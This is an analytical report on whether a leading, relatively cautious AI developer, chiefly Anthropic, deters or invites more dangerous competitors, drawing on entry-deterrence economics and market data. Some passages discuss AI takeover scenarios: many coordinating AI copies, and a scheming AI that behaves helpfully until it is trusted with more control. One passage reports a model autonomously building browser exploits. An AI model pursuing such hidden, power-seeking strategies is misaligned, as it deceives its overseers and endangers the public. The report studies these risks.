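# Does a dominant, reasonably safe AI developer deter or invite more dangerous ones?

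## The question, the terms and the state of the field

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and some of their leaders warn that these systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some developers spend more than others on preventing this. Researchers, executives and critics disagree about whether the world is safer when one of the more careful developers leads the field. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the main real-world example, because its leaders openly argue that a safety-minded company should be at the front.

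On the *deterrence view*, a careful company in the lead makes it harder for reckless ones to succeed, because it takes the customers, staff and investment they would need and sets a standard they have to meet. On the *invitation view*, the same company's success convinces others that they could succeed too, makes the race respectable and pushes rivals to cut corners to keep up. A *dangerous developer* here is one whose systems are more likely to cause a catastrophe than the leader's at the same level of capability. The comparison has to hold capability fixed because a weak model from a careless company may well do less harm than a strong model from a careful one.

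### Number, speed and recklessness

The phrase "more dangerous entrants" combines three effects. A leader can change how many developers try to reach the frontier, how fast they move, and how much risk each of them accepts. One effect can reduce danger while another increases it. For example, a leader with most of the paying customers might convince investors that a new rival has no chance, while also frightening existing rivals into shortening their safety testing.

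The number of developers does not by itself determine the total risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Now suppose a strong leader drives one of the four out of the field, and the other three respond to the pressure by accepting a risk of 8% each. The total rises to 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. If the three accepted only 6% each, the total would fall to about 17%. The break-even point is roughly 6.6% each. Real risks are not independent, because developers share methods and learn from one another's accidents, but the same point holds.

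Speed matters partly because it raises risk, as a follower that has to ship in two months has less time for testing. It also gives lawmakers, hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software less time to prepare for a new capability, even if the developer that introduces it is careful.

### Compared with what?

Saying that a leader deters or invites dangerous developers means comparing the actual world with one in which that leader is absent, weaker or slower. These three comparisons can give different answers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If they had not, its researchers and its investors' money would quite possibly have gone to less careful rivals. A weaker Anthropic would have the same policies but be in third or fourth place, while a slower one could lead but would hold its models back. Someone can coherently think that founding the company was a mistake and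 that, now it exists, it does more good in first place than in third.

Participants do not always say which comparison they are making. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that his strategy of raising industry standards by example works far better from the frontier. The comparison there is between a leading Anthropic and a trailing one, not between either of those and no Anthropic at all.

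We also cannot observe how many developers would have entered the field without a dominant, reasonably safe one, which limits what news of a new entrant can tell us. In June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released a language model, LongCat 2.0, which reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of that month. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts Meituan among dozens of Chinese firms now producing competitive models. Meituan may have been drawn in by the success of American developers, by the example of other Chinese firms, or by the spread of usable Chinese chips, on which it trained the whole model. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and growth of that kind makes entry easier whoever is leading. The number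 of developers should therefore rise under either view.

### Leaders, followers and entrants

In this report, a *cautious leader* is a developer at or near the front of AI capability that spends more on safety than its rivals would in the same position. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Amodei points, for example, to strict safeguards against biological misuse that cost the company business. The definition is hard to apply because a company with money and a lead can be cautious in ways that a struggling one cannot. A difference in behaviour between first place and fifth may therefore reflect the companies' positions rather than their commitment to safety.

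*Followers* already compete at the frontier but are behind. Google was one for much of 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model Google released that September was its first proprietary one above its smaller "Flash" class in over seven months. It scored 23 points above its predecessor on a widely used ranking and put Google back among the top three developers. *Entrants* were not at the frontier and are trying to reach it. They can be new companies, state-backed projects or large firms from another business, such as Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. DeepSeek, whose model shook American technology stocks in early 2025, began as a side project at a hedge fund.

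The *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe that until the follower gets there, so analysts measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day a publicly available proprietary frontier model matched the score of a follower's model, then counts the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the figure was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better release. The measure grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model.

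Followers can learn some of what they need from the leader. *Spillover* is knowledge or capability that passes from the leader to others without payment, through published papers, staff who change jobs, public releases or imitation. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was 130 days behind the proprietary frontier when it appeared. It is hard to say how much DeepSeek owed to OpenAI's example and how much to its own research, but a public demonstration that an approach works helps anyone deciding what to try next a good deal.

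*Distillation* is a more direct route. A follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. Leaders try to stop this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors.

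An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its maker cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. In an isolated test environment, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, asked the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out attacks on users who had not yet received them. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six recent versions, without human input, for about $1,000 each. This kind of attack had previously required considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model.

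### The field in December 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the field and are roughly level. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174, up from the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts both new models at the top of the index.

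The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI calculates, so Anthropic's five-point advantage that week corresponded to about four months of average progress. OpenAI plainly had a stronger model nearly ready, since it could not have done four months' work in eight days, and the apparent gap came mostly from the order of the two launches. Raschka notes that in his own figures, too, companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. Public scores show what each company released and when, so they are only a loose guide to the lead that matters for either view.

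Google is close behind. For a while it led a separate ranking, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), dated 28 October, reports that lead. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, the next day, and it ranked third in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

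The order also depends on the test. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beats every rival on agentic scientific research and robotics, while Fable 5.2 leads on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ran 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. In an earlier breakdown by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic by three points in software engineering. Overall scores also leave the order uncertain. Epoch AI's statisticians put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%.

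Developers outside these three companies are further behind, and estimates of their lag vary more. On 3 December, by Raschka's method, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, equal to 8 points on its index. At the usual 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier must have risen unusually fast in the periods measured, and converting points to months is only approximate. In cybersecurity, where a dangerous follower could do early damage, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

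Some open-weight models, such as Ergo, are not Chinese, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. Epoch AI has a longer record that covers both open and closed Chinese models. Since 2023 they have trailed American models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, and every leading model in that period was American. Computing power probably explains part of the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

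No developer is dominant now. Anthropic leads some rankings by a little, some of the time, and its closest rivals can answer a release within weeks. Any evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how competitors respond to a cautious leader therefore applies to narrow leads. A wide lead might have quite different effects. A follower two years behind may give up or seek a merger, whereas one two months behind works harder to catch up. A leader only weeks ahead also can't delay much for the sake of caution without losing its lead. The gap could still widen, for example if the best AI systems begin to speed up their owners' research. Fable 5.2 did score above the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is a single data point.

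"Reasonably safe" is as contested as "dominant". Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, says a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires, and he calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. Others judge the company more harshly, while Amodei defends its record. This report judges a cautious leader's safety only relative to other developers, so a developer can qualify and still be dangerous in absolute terms. In that case, any count of the harm should include harm from its own models.

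### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with how rivals react when a careful developer pulls ahead. If they are discouraged, or feel able to copy its caution, that supports the deterrence view. If they rush to catch up, each advance by the leader makes development elsewhere somewhat less safe. Rivals may react differently from one another, since one with a real chance of taking the lead has different incentives from one that only wants a cheap product.

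Incumbency matters most for the number of developers. In some industries, an established firm's customers, scale and reputation keep newcomers out for decades. The deterrence view depends on AI resembling those industries, and spillover, distillation and open weights are all evidence against this. Meituan's arrival in a single month also suggests that newcomers can still enter, although reaching the top of a marketplace for AI models is much easier than reaching the frontier.

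Safety practices can spread between developers, as capabilities can. If rivals adopt the leader's testing and safeguards, because of pressure from customers and regulators or because the methods prove useful, the leader reduces the risk that others accept even if it deters nobody. If rivals adopt only the techniques that make models stronger, the spillover supports the invitation view.

A leader might still protect people against developers it has failed to deter, by using its better models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else can exploit them. A lead of three to six months over open-weight models would leave it little time to do this. The Firefox experiment suggests how short that time could be, because the attacks started from repairs that the defenders had already published but that had not yet reached users.

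## The case that a cautious leader keeps dangerous developers out

A company enters a market when it expects to earn more there than it costs to enter. If a cautious developer already serves the AI market well, a newcomer can expect to earn less, and some reckless newcomers will not try. Economists call this entry deterrence and have studied it since the 1970s. Their theory applies equally to careful and careless incumbents. The case for a cautious incumbent is that some company will lead the market and deter others in any event, so it is better if that company takes the risks seriously.

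### Building before rivals arrive

An incumbent cannot keep newcomers out just by threatening a price war. Once a newcomer has entered, a price war would cost the incumbent money too, and the incumbent would usually earn more by sharing the market. A newcomer that works this out will ignore the threat.

Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that incumbents get around this by building spare capacity that they use only if a rival appears. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, looked more closely at how an incumbent's early decisions change what a newcomer expects. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, he found that Spence's result depends on a threat the incumbent would have no reason to carry out. In Dixit's version, capacity can still deter entry because the incumbent has already paid for it and cannot get the money back. Extra output then costs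 the incumbent little, so it would keep producing a lot after a rival entered.

As an invented example, suppose a company alone in a market earns 100, and two companies sharing it earn 40 each. Entry costs a newcomer 30, so it gains 10 and enters. Now suppose the incumbent has already built a very large data centre, so it will keep selling cheaply whatever happens. The newcomer can then expect to earn only 25, which is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The incumbent keeps 100 instead of 40, so the data centre is a good investment if the extra capacity cost less than 60.

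AI developers spend heavily on data centres before they know who their rivals will be, and a newcomer cannot quickly match that capacity. Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, find that deterrence can arise because firms need time to build, and in their model the incumbent may hold idle capacity. Chips are a rather weak commitment, though, because a company can use them to train its next model or rent them out. A newcomer may therefore reasonably hope that the incumbent will move its chips to other work instead of flooding the market.

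A rich newcomer can also use the tactic against the incumbent. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Ramey considers firms with fixed costs that they can avoid by shutting down. In this model, an entrant can commit to so much capacity that the incumbent is better off leaving, and the incumbent typically has to build less capacity rather than more to prevent this. Few start-ups could try this in AI, but a large technology company or a government could.

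Scale alone can protect only a limited amount of an incumbent's profit. Schmalensee (1981) modified Dixit's model slightly and found that, under common assumptions about demand, this limit equals the capital cost of the smallest efficient firm. If the smallest efficient AI developer hypothetically needed $20 billion of capital, scale could protect at most $20 billion of the incumbent's monopoly profit, counted over all future years. Schmalensee concluded that scale is generally not an important barrier to entry. Frontier AI could be an exception because it needs so much capital. But a follower that can distil a stronger model needs less, and any fall in the cost of catching up lowers the limit.

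This argument depends on the newcomer seeking profit in the market it enters. A government may pay for a national AI project that loses money for years. Meituan can use its own language model in its delivery business, whatever it earns from selling access to others. Anthropic's founders set out to change how the industry behaves as well as to sell a product. Such developers enter if profit plus these other benefits exceeds the cost, and an incumbent can reduce only the profit. It can therefore most easily deter ordinary commercial developers, who are not obviously the most dangerous.

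### Outbidding the newcomer

An incumbent can also try to get the next innovation first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that it will often outspend a newcomer to do so. According to Salant's summary of their thesis in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), this holds even for a monopolist that is worse at research than its rivals.

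Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer are bidding for a patent that would let the newcomer into the market. The incumbent earns 100 if it wins and 40 if it loses, so it will pay up to 60. The newcomer earns 40 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will pay up to 40. The incumbent can bid 41 and win, even if it has no use for the patent. The incumbent has more at stake whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, which is usual because competition lowers prices.

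The usual case may not hold for AI. If the newcomer's product appeals to customers the incumbent could not reach, the two might earn 55 each. The incumbent would then pay at most 45 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay up to 55 to get in.

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect incumbents to be less eager to innovate than newcomers. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its product, and a new invention would earn its owner 150 but make that product worthless. If nobody else is pursuing the invention, the incumbent gains only 50 from it, while a newcomer would gain the full 150. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. It disappears in Gilbert and Newbery's contest, because the incumbent knows that a rival will take the invention if it does not. The incumbent then compares 150 with nothing, so it will bid as much as the newcomer.

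Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the replacement effect returns if nobody knows when the invention will arrive. The incumbent keeps its present income until someone succeeds, so faster research also ends that income sooner. Suppose it earns 10 a year, worth 100 in total at a discount rate of 10%. Let *x* be the yearly rate at which the incumbent's research succeeds and *y* the newcomer's. Before research costs, the incumbent's position is worth (10 + 150*x*) / (0.1 + *x* + *y*) and the newcomer's is worth 150*y* / (0.1 + *x* + *y*).

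If both rates are 0.2, or roughly one chance in five each year, the incumbent's position is worth 80 and the newcomer's 60. Raising the incumbent's rate to 0.3 increases the value of its position to about 92, a gain of 12. Raising the newcomer's rate instead increases the value of its position to 75, a gain of 15. The newcomer has the stronger reason to spend more on research because it has no existing income to lose. Progress in AI is uncertain and a good new model can make older ones nearly unsaleable, so Reinganum's assumptions seem to fit frontier research fairly well but me-too products poorly.

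A company that copies an existing model knows roughly what the work will take, so the bidding contest is the better guide to that kind of entry.

Whether a lead deters rivals also depends on whether past research gives a firm a lasting advantage. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) compares two groups of earlier models. In the first, progress is predictable and accumulates, and any lead, however small, lets the front-runner behave like a monopolist and still get the patent first. In the second, past research has no effect on the chance of success today, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one makes the discovery. AI has features of both, since data, computing power and experience accumulate, but spillover lets followers skip some of the work.

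Kiedaisch builds Gilbert and Newbery's mechanism into a model of economic growth in which incumbents end up doing all the research and stay in front. Some real companies patent substitutes for their own technology before rivals can. Ceccagnoli finds that this pays best for incumbents that have considerable market power and face a threat of entry.

Salant objects that the whole result depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent. In the example, a patent held by the newcomer is worth 40 to the newcomer and 60 to the incumbent, so both gain if the newcomer sells it for 50. Whoever is better at research should then do the research, and a sale or merger restores the monopoly afterwards. Salant adds that the newcomer is as likely to end up owning the incumbent's patent as the incumbent is to end up owning the newcomer's. This is a problem for the deterrence view because, although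 the market still has one seller, the prospect of a buyout encourages people to start new research companies, and the cautious company may not be the one that survives.

AI developers also have nothing quite like the patent in these models. Reaching a capability first does not stop a rival from reaching it later, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier. The incumbent can get only a few months alone with each new capability, which is worth much less than a permanent monopoly.

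When there are several incumbents, each has a reason to leave the cost of deterring a newcomer to the others. Suppose three companies each earn a profit of 25, and if a fourth entered, all four would earn 18. The newcomer would pay up to 18 to get in. The incumbents would lose 21 between them, so together they would pay more than that to keep it out, but each would lose only 7 and would not pay 18 alone. They could share the cost, though competition authorities would probably object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in roughly this position now.

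### Customers, researchers, capital and chips

A leader can also unintentionally hinder dangerous developers by using resources they need. Researchers, chips and investment that go to Anthropic are not available to a careless rival. The size of this effect depends on whether the supply of these resources is fixed.

For example, if chip factories cannot make any more, every chip the leader buys is one that another buyer doesn't get. If they can, the leader's order raises the price a little, so manufacturers produce more and other buyers order less. Suppose a 10% rise in price leads other buyers to cut their orders by 10% and manufacturers to increase output by 5%. About two thirds of the leader's extra chips then come from other buyers. If manufacturers increase output by 30% instead, the share falls to a quarter.

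Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips is nearly fixed over a few months but can grow over several years. World AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, which suggests that supply responds strongly to demand. If a leader's purchases raise chip prices, the buyers who drop out are those least able to pay, and they may be universities or small businesses with no dangerous plans. Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips, so a large American order for American-designed chips would have done little to stop it.

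*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides some direct evidence about customers. Fradkin tracked daily usage on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of three new models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell, but usage of competing models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost usage at the same time. He also found no obvious losses after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the model was then free and Google limited how much people could use it. He concludes that some releases expand the market instead of taking users from rivals.

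This is evidence against the idea that a leader deprives its competitors of customers, and it suggests that the example in which two companies earn 55 each may be more realistic than the one in which they earn 40. However, Fradkin measured usage, not profit, and total usage on OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day to over 250 billion during those three months. In a market growing that fast, a rival whose usage stays level is losing share, and it might have grown if the new model had not appeared.

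Fradkin also found that popular apps use several companies' models at once, so a newcomer only has to persuade an app's makers to try one more model, not to abandon the leader. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular even though it cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding test, so incumbents keep some loyalty. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly. Large companies with long contracts are probably harder for a newcomer to win.

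The best-known argument about researchers and capital comes from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he imagines everyone who shares his worries about AI leaving the industry. He expects the remaining developers to "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". He would like AI progress to slow, but he thinks this would slow it only slightly and make the overall outcome worse.

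Karnofsky attributes the slight slowdown to people who work on AI capabilities because they care about safety and would otherwise not do such work. When Anthropic hires one of them, it takes nobody away from a reckless rival, and the field moves a little faster. The scarcity argument applies only to staff who would otherwise have gone to a competitor, so its strength depends on what share of Anthropic's staff they make up.

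### Filled opportunities

A dangerous AI system that starts small could grow by selling services, breaking into badly secured computers to run copies of itself, or gaining the trust of officials. If well-behaved AI already does the profitable work, has closed the security holes and holds the trusted positions, these methods become harder and the dangerous system grows more slowly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, states this case briefly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that avoiding disaster would require a "pivotal act", a single drastic step to stop anyone from building a lethal AI. Christiano thinks that well-behaved systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not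 intend, might have used to grow explosively. He gives no supporting argument for this view or for most of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky.

Suppose people with well-behaved AI control 99% of the world's computers, money and other resources, and a dangerous AI controls 1%. The dangerous AI should end up with about 1% of the influence, because the others can use any method it uses to gain influence. Alignment researchers call this premise the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Karnofsky similarly says that having 90% of resources on the good side has usually been enough in the past. He adds that AI systems from several responsible companies could detect and counter a rogue one.

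The assumption can fail in several ways. People may not trust even a well-behaved AI to secure their nuclear weapons, and they will not let it break the law, while a rogue system would ignore such limits. Some harms are also easier to cause than to prevent. Shutting down a power grid may take far fewer resources than protecting it, in which case owning 99% of the economy would be little defence. The argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that grows by earning money than for one that can do great damage while still small. How far defenders can close these gaps in time depends on the length of the leader's head start.

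Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that individuals rarely seize power because everyone else outnumbers them, and even a dictator needs a large coalition of supporters. A criminal can't use the proceeds of a crime to become a million people, but an AI system could do something close to that by copying itself, so being outnumbered restrains it less. Shulman also warns that a large population of AI systems might be able to take over at once if they coordinated, which is a problem for any plan that relies on AI already being widespread.

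The plan also requires that the AI filling these positions really is well behaved. Karnofsky points out that the best strategy for an AI intending to take over might be to do nothing suspicious, be as helpful as possible and wait for people to put it in charge of more and more. If the leader's own models were doing this, deploying them widely would put dangerous AI in the positions the plan was meant to keep it out of.

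Caution can also keep a leader from filling opportunities. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them in the meantime. The delay kept a powerful tool away from attackers, but it also left other developers free to take most of the commercial work that such models could do.

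People sometimes compare this with the principle of competitive exclusion in ecology, which holds that two species living on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) gave the idea its modern name. Suppose species A can maintain its numbers with at least 4 units of food, while species B needs at least 5. As A multiplies, it eats the supply down to 4 units, and B dies out. The two could coexist indefinitely only if they needed exactly the same amount.

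That reasoning holds exactly if there is a single limiting resource, conditions stay constant and the competition lasts long enough to eliminate the loser. The nearest equivalent in AI would be two developers selling interchangeable models to the same customers, with the price falling until only the cheaper producer can cover its costs. Actual developers differ in the customers they attract and the chips they can get, and their models change every few months. Fradkin found that apps use several models at once, which looks more like species coexisting by eating somewhat different foods.

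The principle also gives no advantage to the first arrival, so A still wins if B already occupies the habitat. An incumbent keeps its place only while it is the more efficient competitor, and spending on safety can make it less efficient. If a cautious developer needs a price of 5 to survive and a careless one needs 4, under competitive exclusion the careless one displaces the cautious one. Karnofsky answers that good safety measures can cost very little. Customers may also pay more for a product they trust, which would help cover the cost.

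Ecologists have questioned the competitive exclusion principle. Cole (1960), in *Competitive Exclusion*, saw little justification for it in its usual form and worried that a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect evidence. Simha and colleagues (2022) note that it is hard to refute because it obliges ecologists to find some difference between species whenever they coexist. They also trace Hardin's justification to the economics of his day, which pictured individuals competing in an open market. Because the principle draws partly on economics, it should not count as independent evidence for a claim about markets.

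### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei (2026) says he founded Anthropic on the theory that one company could reduce the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. His argument does not require rivals to leave the market. They could adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published. Its responsible practices would attract the best people, which would push competitors to match those practices, and its published risk analyses would help the public oversee the industry. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

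Amodei's main example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of a particular responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. After a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate this influence because it works through many separate decisions, much like Adam Smith's invisible hand. He accepts that commercial competition also produces a real race to the bottom.

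The mechanism is plausible, and like the argument about researchers, it depends on talent being scarce. A company that could easily replace a lost candidate would have no reason to care why that person went elsewhere. The mechanism should therefore work best on developers that compete for the same few hundred people in the same cities, and hardly at all on a Chinese company or a state laboratory that recruits from a different pool. Amodei is also describing his own company's success. Rivals may be interested in a practice without adopting it, and showing that they adopted Anthropic's practices would require evidence from the rivals themselves.

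Karnofsky wants Anthropic to develop cheap safety measures, since competitors are more likely to copy them, whereas Amodei emphasises expensive ones. In October 2026, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. According to Constantin's report of the exchange, they included the delay to the Mythos-class models, which Amodei said had probably used up much of a lead of several months, and strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. Expensive decisions are better evidence that a company means what it says, but a less committed rival has the most reason not to copy them, especially if it is winning customers by refusing to.

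In the November essay, Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company in first place can do more to push others to raise their standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. That means Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence. He does not estimate how much influence it would lose or how much the field would slow down.

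Amodei proposes slowing everyone at once. His essay outlines American legislation that would set the pace of frontier development and limit how far AI systems can take over the work of improving themselves. It also describes first steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Such a law would let a cautious leader slow down without losing its lead to an American rival. It would not bind Chinese developers, for whom he proposes international coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

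## The case that a cautious leader draws dangerous developers in

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 after nearly two years, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by letting Chinese developers learn from its models through distillation, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He worries more about Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China, which he thinks has made cooperation harder.

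Other critics add that Anthropic makes a dangerous business respectable. The argument that a cautious leader draws in more dangerous developers therefore relies on several mechanisms, some much better supported than others.

### Showing that it can be done

A successful leader takes customers, which reduces what a newcomer could earn. But its success also shows that the technology works and that people will pay for it, which raises the newcomer's estimate of its own chance of succeeding.

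Suppose entry costs 10, success would pay 40, and investors think a newcomer has a one in five chance of succeeding. The expected return is 8, so they don't invest. Then a leader succeeds, and they raise their estimate to three in five, which makes the expected return 24. To keep the newcomer out, the leader would have to cut the payoff from 40 to below about 17. Investors learn more from a leader's success when they know little about the market, so the same leader might attract newcomers to a young market and deter them from a mature one.

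Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 publicly showed how much money there could be in advanced AI. Two months earlier, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the valuation could approach $2 trillion. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, complains that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anyone else with capital could also conclude that recursive self-improvement would be profitable.

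Demonstrations guide research as well as investment. When OpenAI offered a language model that could fill a gap in the middle of a document, researchers elsewhere could guess a method without seeing its code. Such models write only forwards, so a developer could move a passage from each training document to the end and mark the gap with a symbol. The model would then learn to write the missing passage after reading the text on both sides of it.

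Defenders of a cautious leader can answer that somebody else would soon have shown the same thing. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within about a week, so rivals probably learned little from it that they would not have learned by the end of the month. This answer works well when the leader has close competitors, but badly when it is far ahead or has a commercial success that nobody else was about to have.

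### Making imitation cheaper

Zarkesh does not estimate how much distillation of Anthropic's models has helped Chinese developers. In principle, the leader's contribution is the difference between its model and the next best one on sale, because a follower that could not query Claude would query a competitor's model instead. That difference is small while three companies are nearly level, but it would be large if one company were a year ahead and sold access to everyone. A wide lead gives more time for defence, but it also makes the leader's outputs more valuable to copy.

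The leader can limit who uses its best models, as Anthropic did for several months with its Mythos-class models. This reduces sales and protects only against copying through the product. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Moves like his from OpenAI to Anthropic carry knowledge between the leading developers, and Anthropic both gains and loses from such moves.

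### Pressing rivals to hurry

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because they would lose too much by falling behind.

Suppose a leader's new model prompts a rival to launch three months early. The rival needs a model at least as good, so it cannot save much time on training, but it can shorten its tests for dangerous behaviour or its work on the product. Over a year or two, it can also assign its new chips and recruits to capability research. Reassigning its existing safety researchers would be harder, because their skills and motives are often different. So safety may suffer first in testing, and only later in how the rival divides its research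 between safety and capabilities.

A rushed model might also fail in public and lead the company to test the next one more thoroughly. Benton says the problem "is not about one particular company". If Anthropic disappeared, OpenAI would still face competition from Google. His account supports the claim that races are dangerous, but the invitation view also needs a careful leader to press rivals harder than a careless one would, and there is little evidence for that. A careful leader can even relieve the pressure by slowing down, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next large pretraining run.

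Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI dispute that speed and safety conflict. According to Nolan, they say that more capable models usually follow users' intentions better, but can do more harm when they fail to. If so, some of the pressure to make models more capable would also be pressure to make them more reliable. But if failures became half as common and five times as harmful, the expected harm would be two and a half times as great.

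### Making the work respectable

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Someone who would refuse to work for a reckless company may work for a careful one, which adds a capable researcher to the field.

Zarkesh, for example, writes that Anthropic's purpose was much of the reason he joined, and at least some of his work made its models more capable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining to help design Claude's character. The company's reputation attracts people to both kinds of work, and its net effect depends on how many do each and on what they would otherwise have done.

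Respectability may also weaken warnings. Outsiders who hear a company warn of a risk of extinction, and then see it build the product anyway, may reasonably decide that it doesn't mean the warning. Coxon tried to head off this conclusion in his resignation thread, writing that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often sound calmer in the press than in private.

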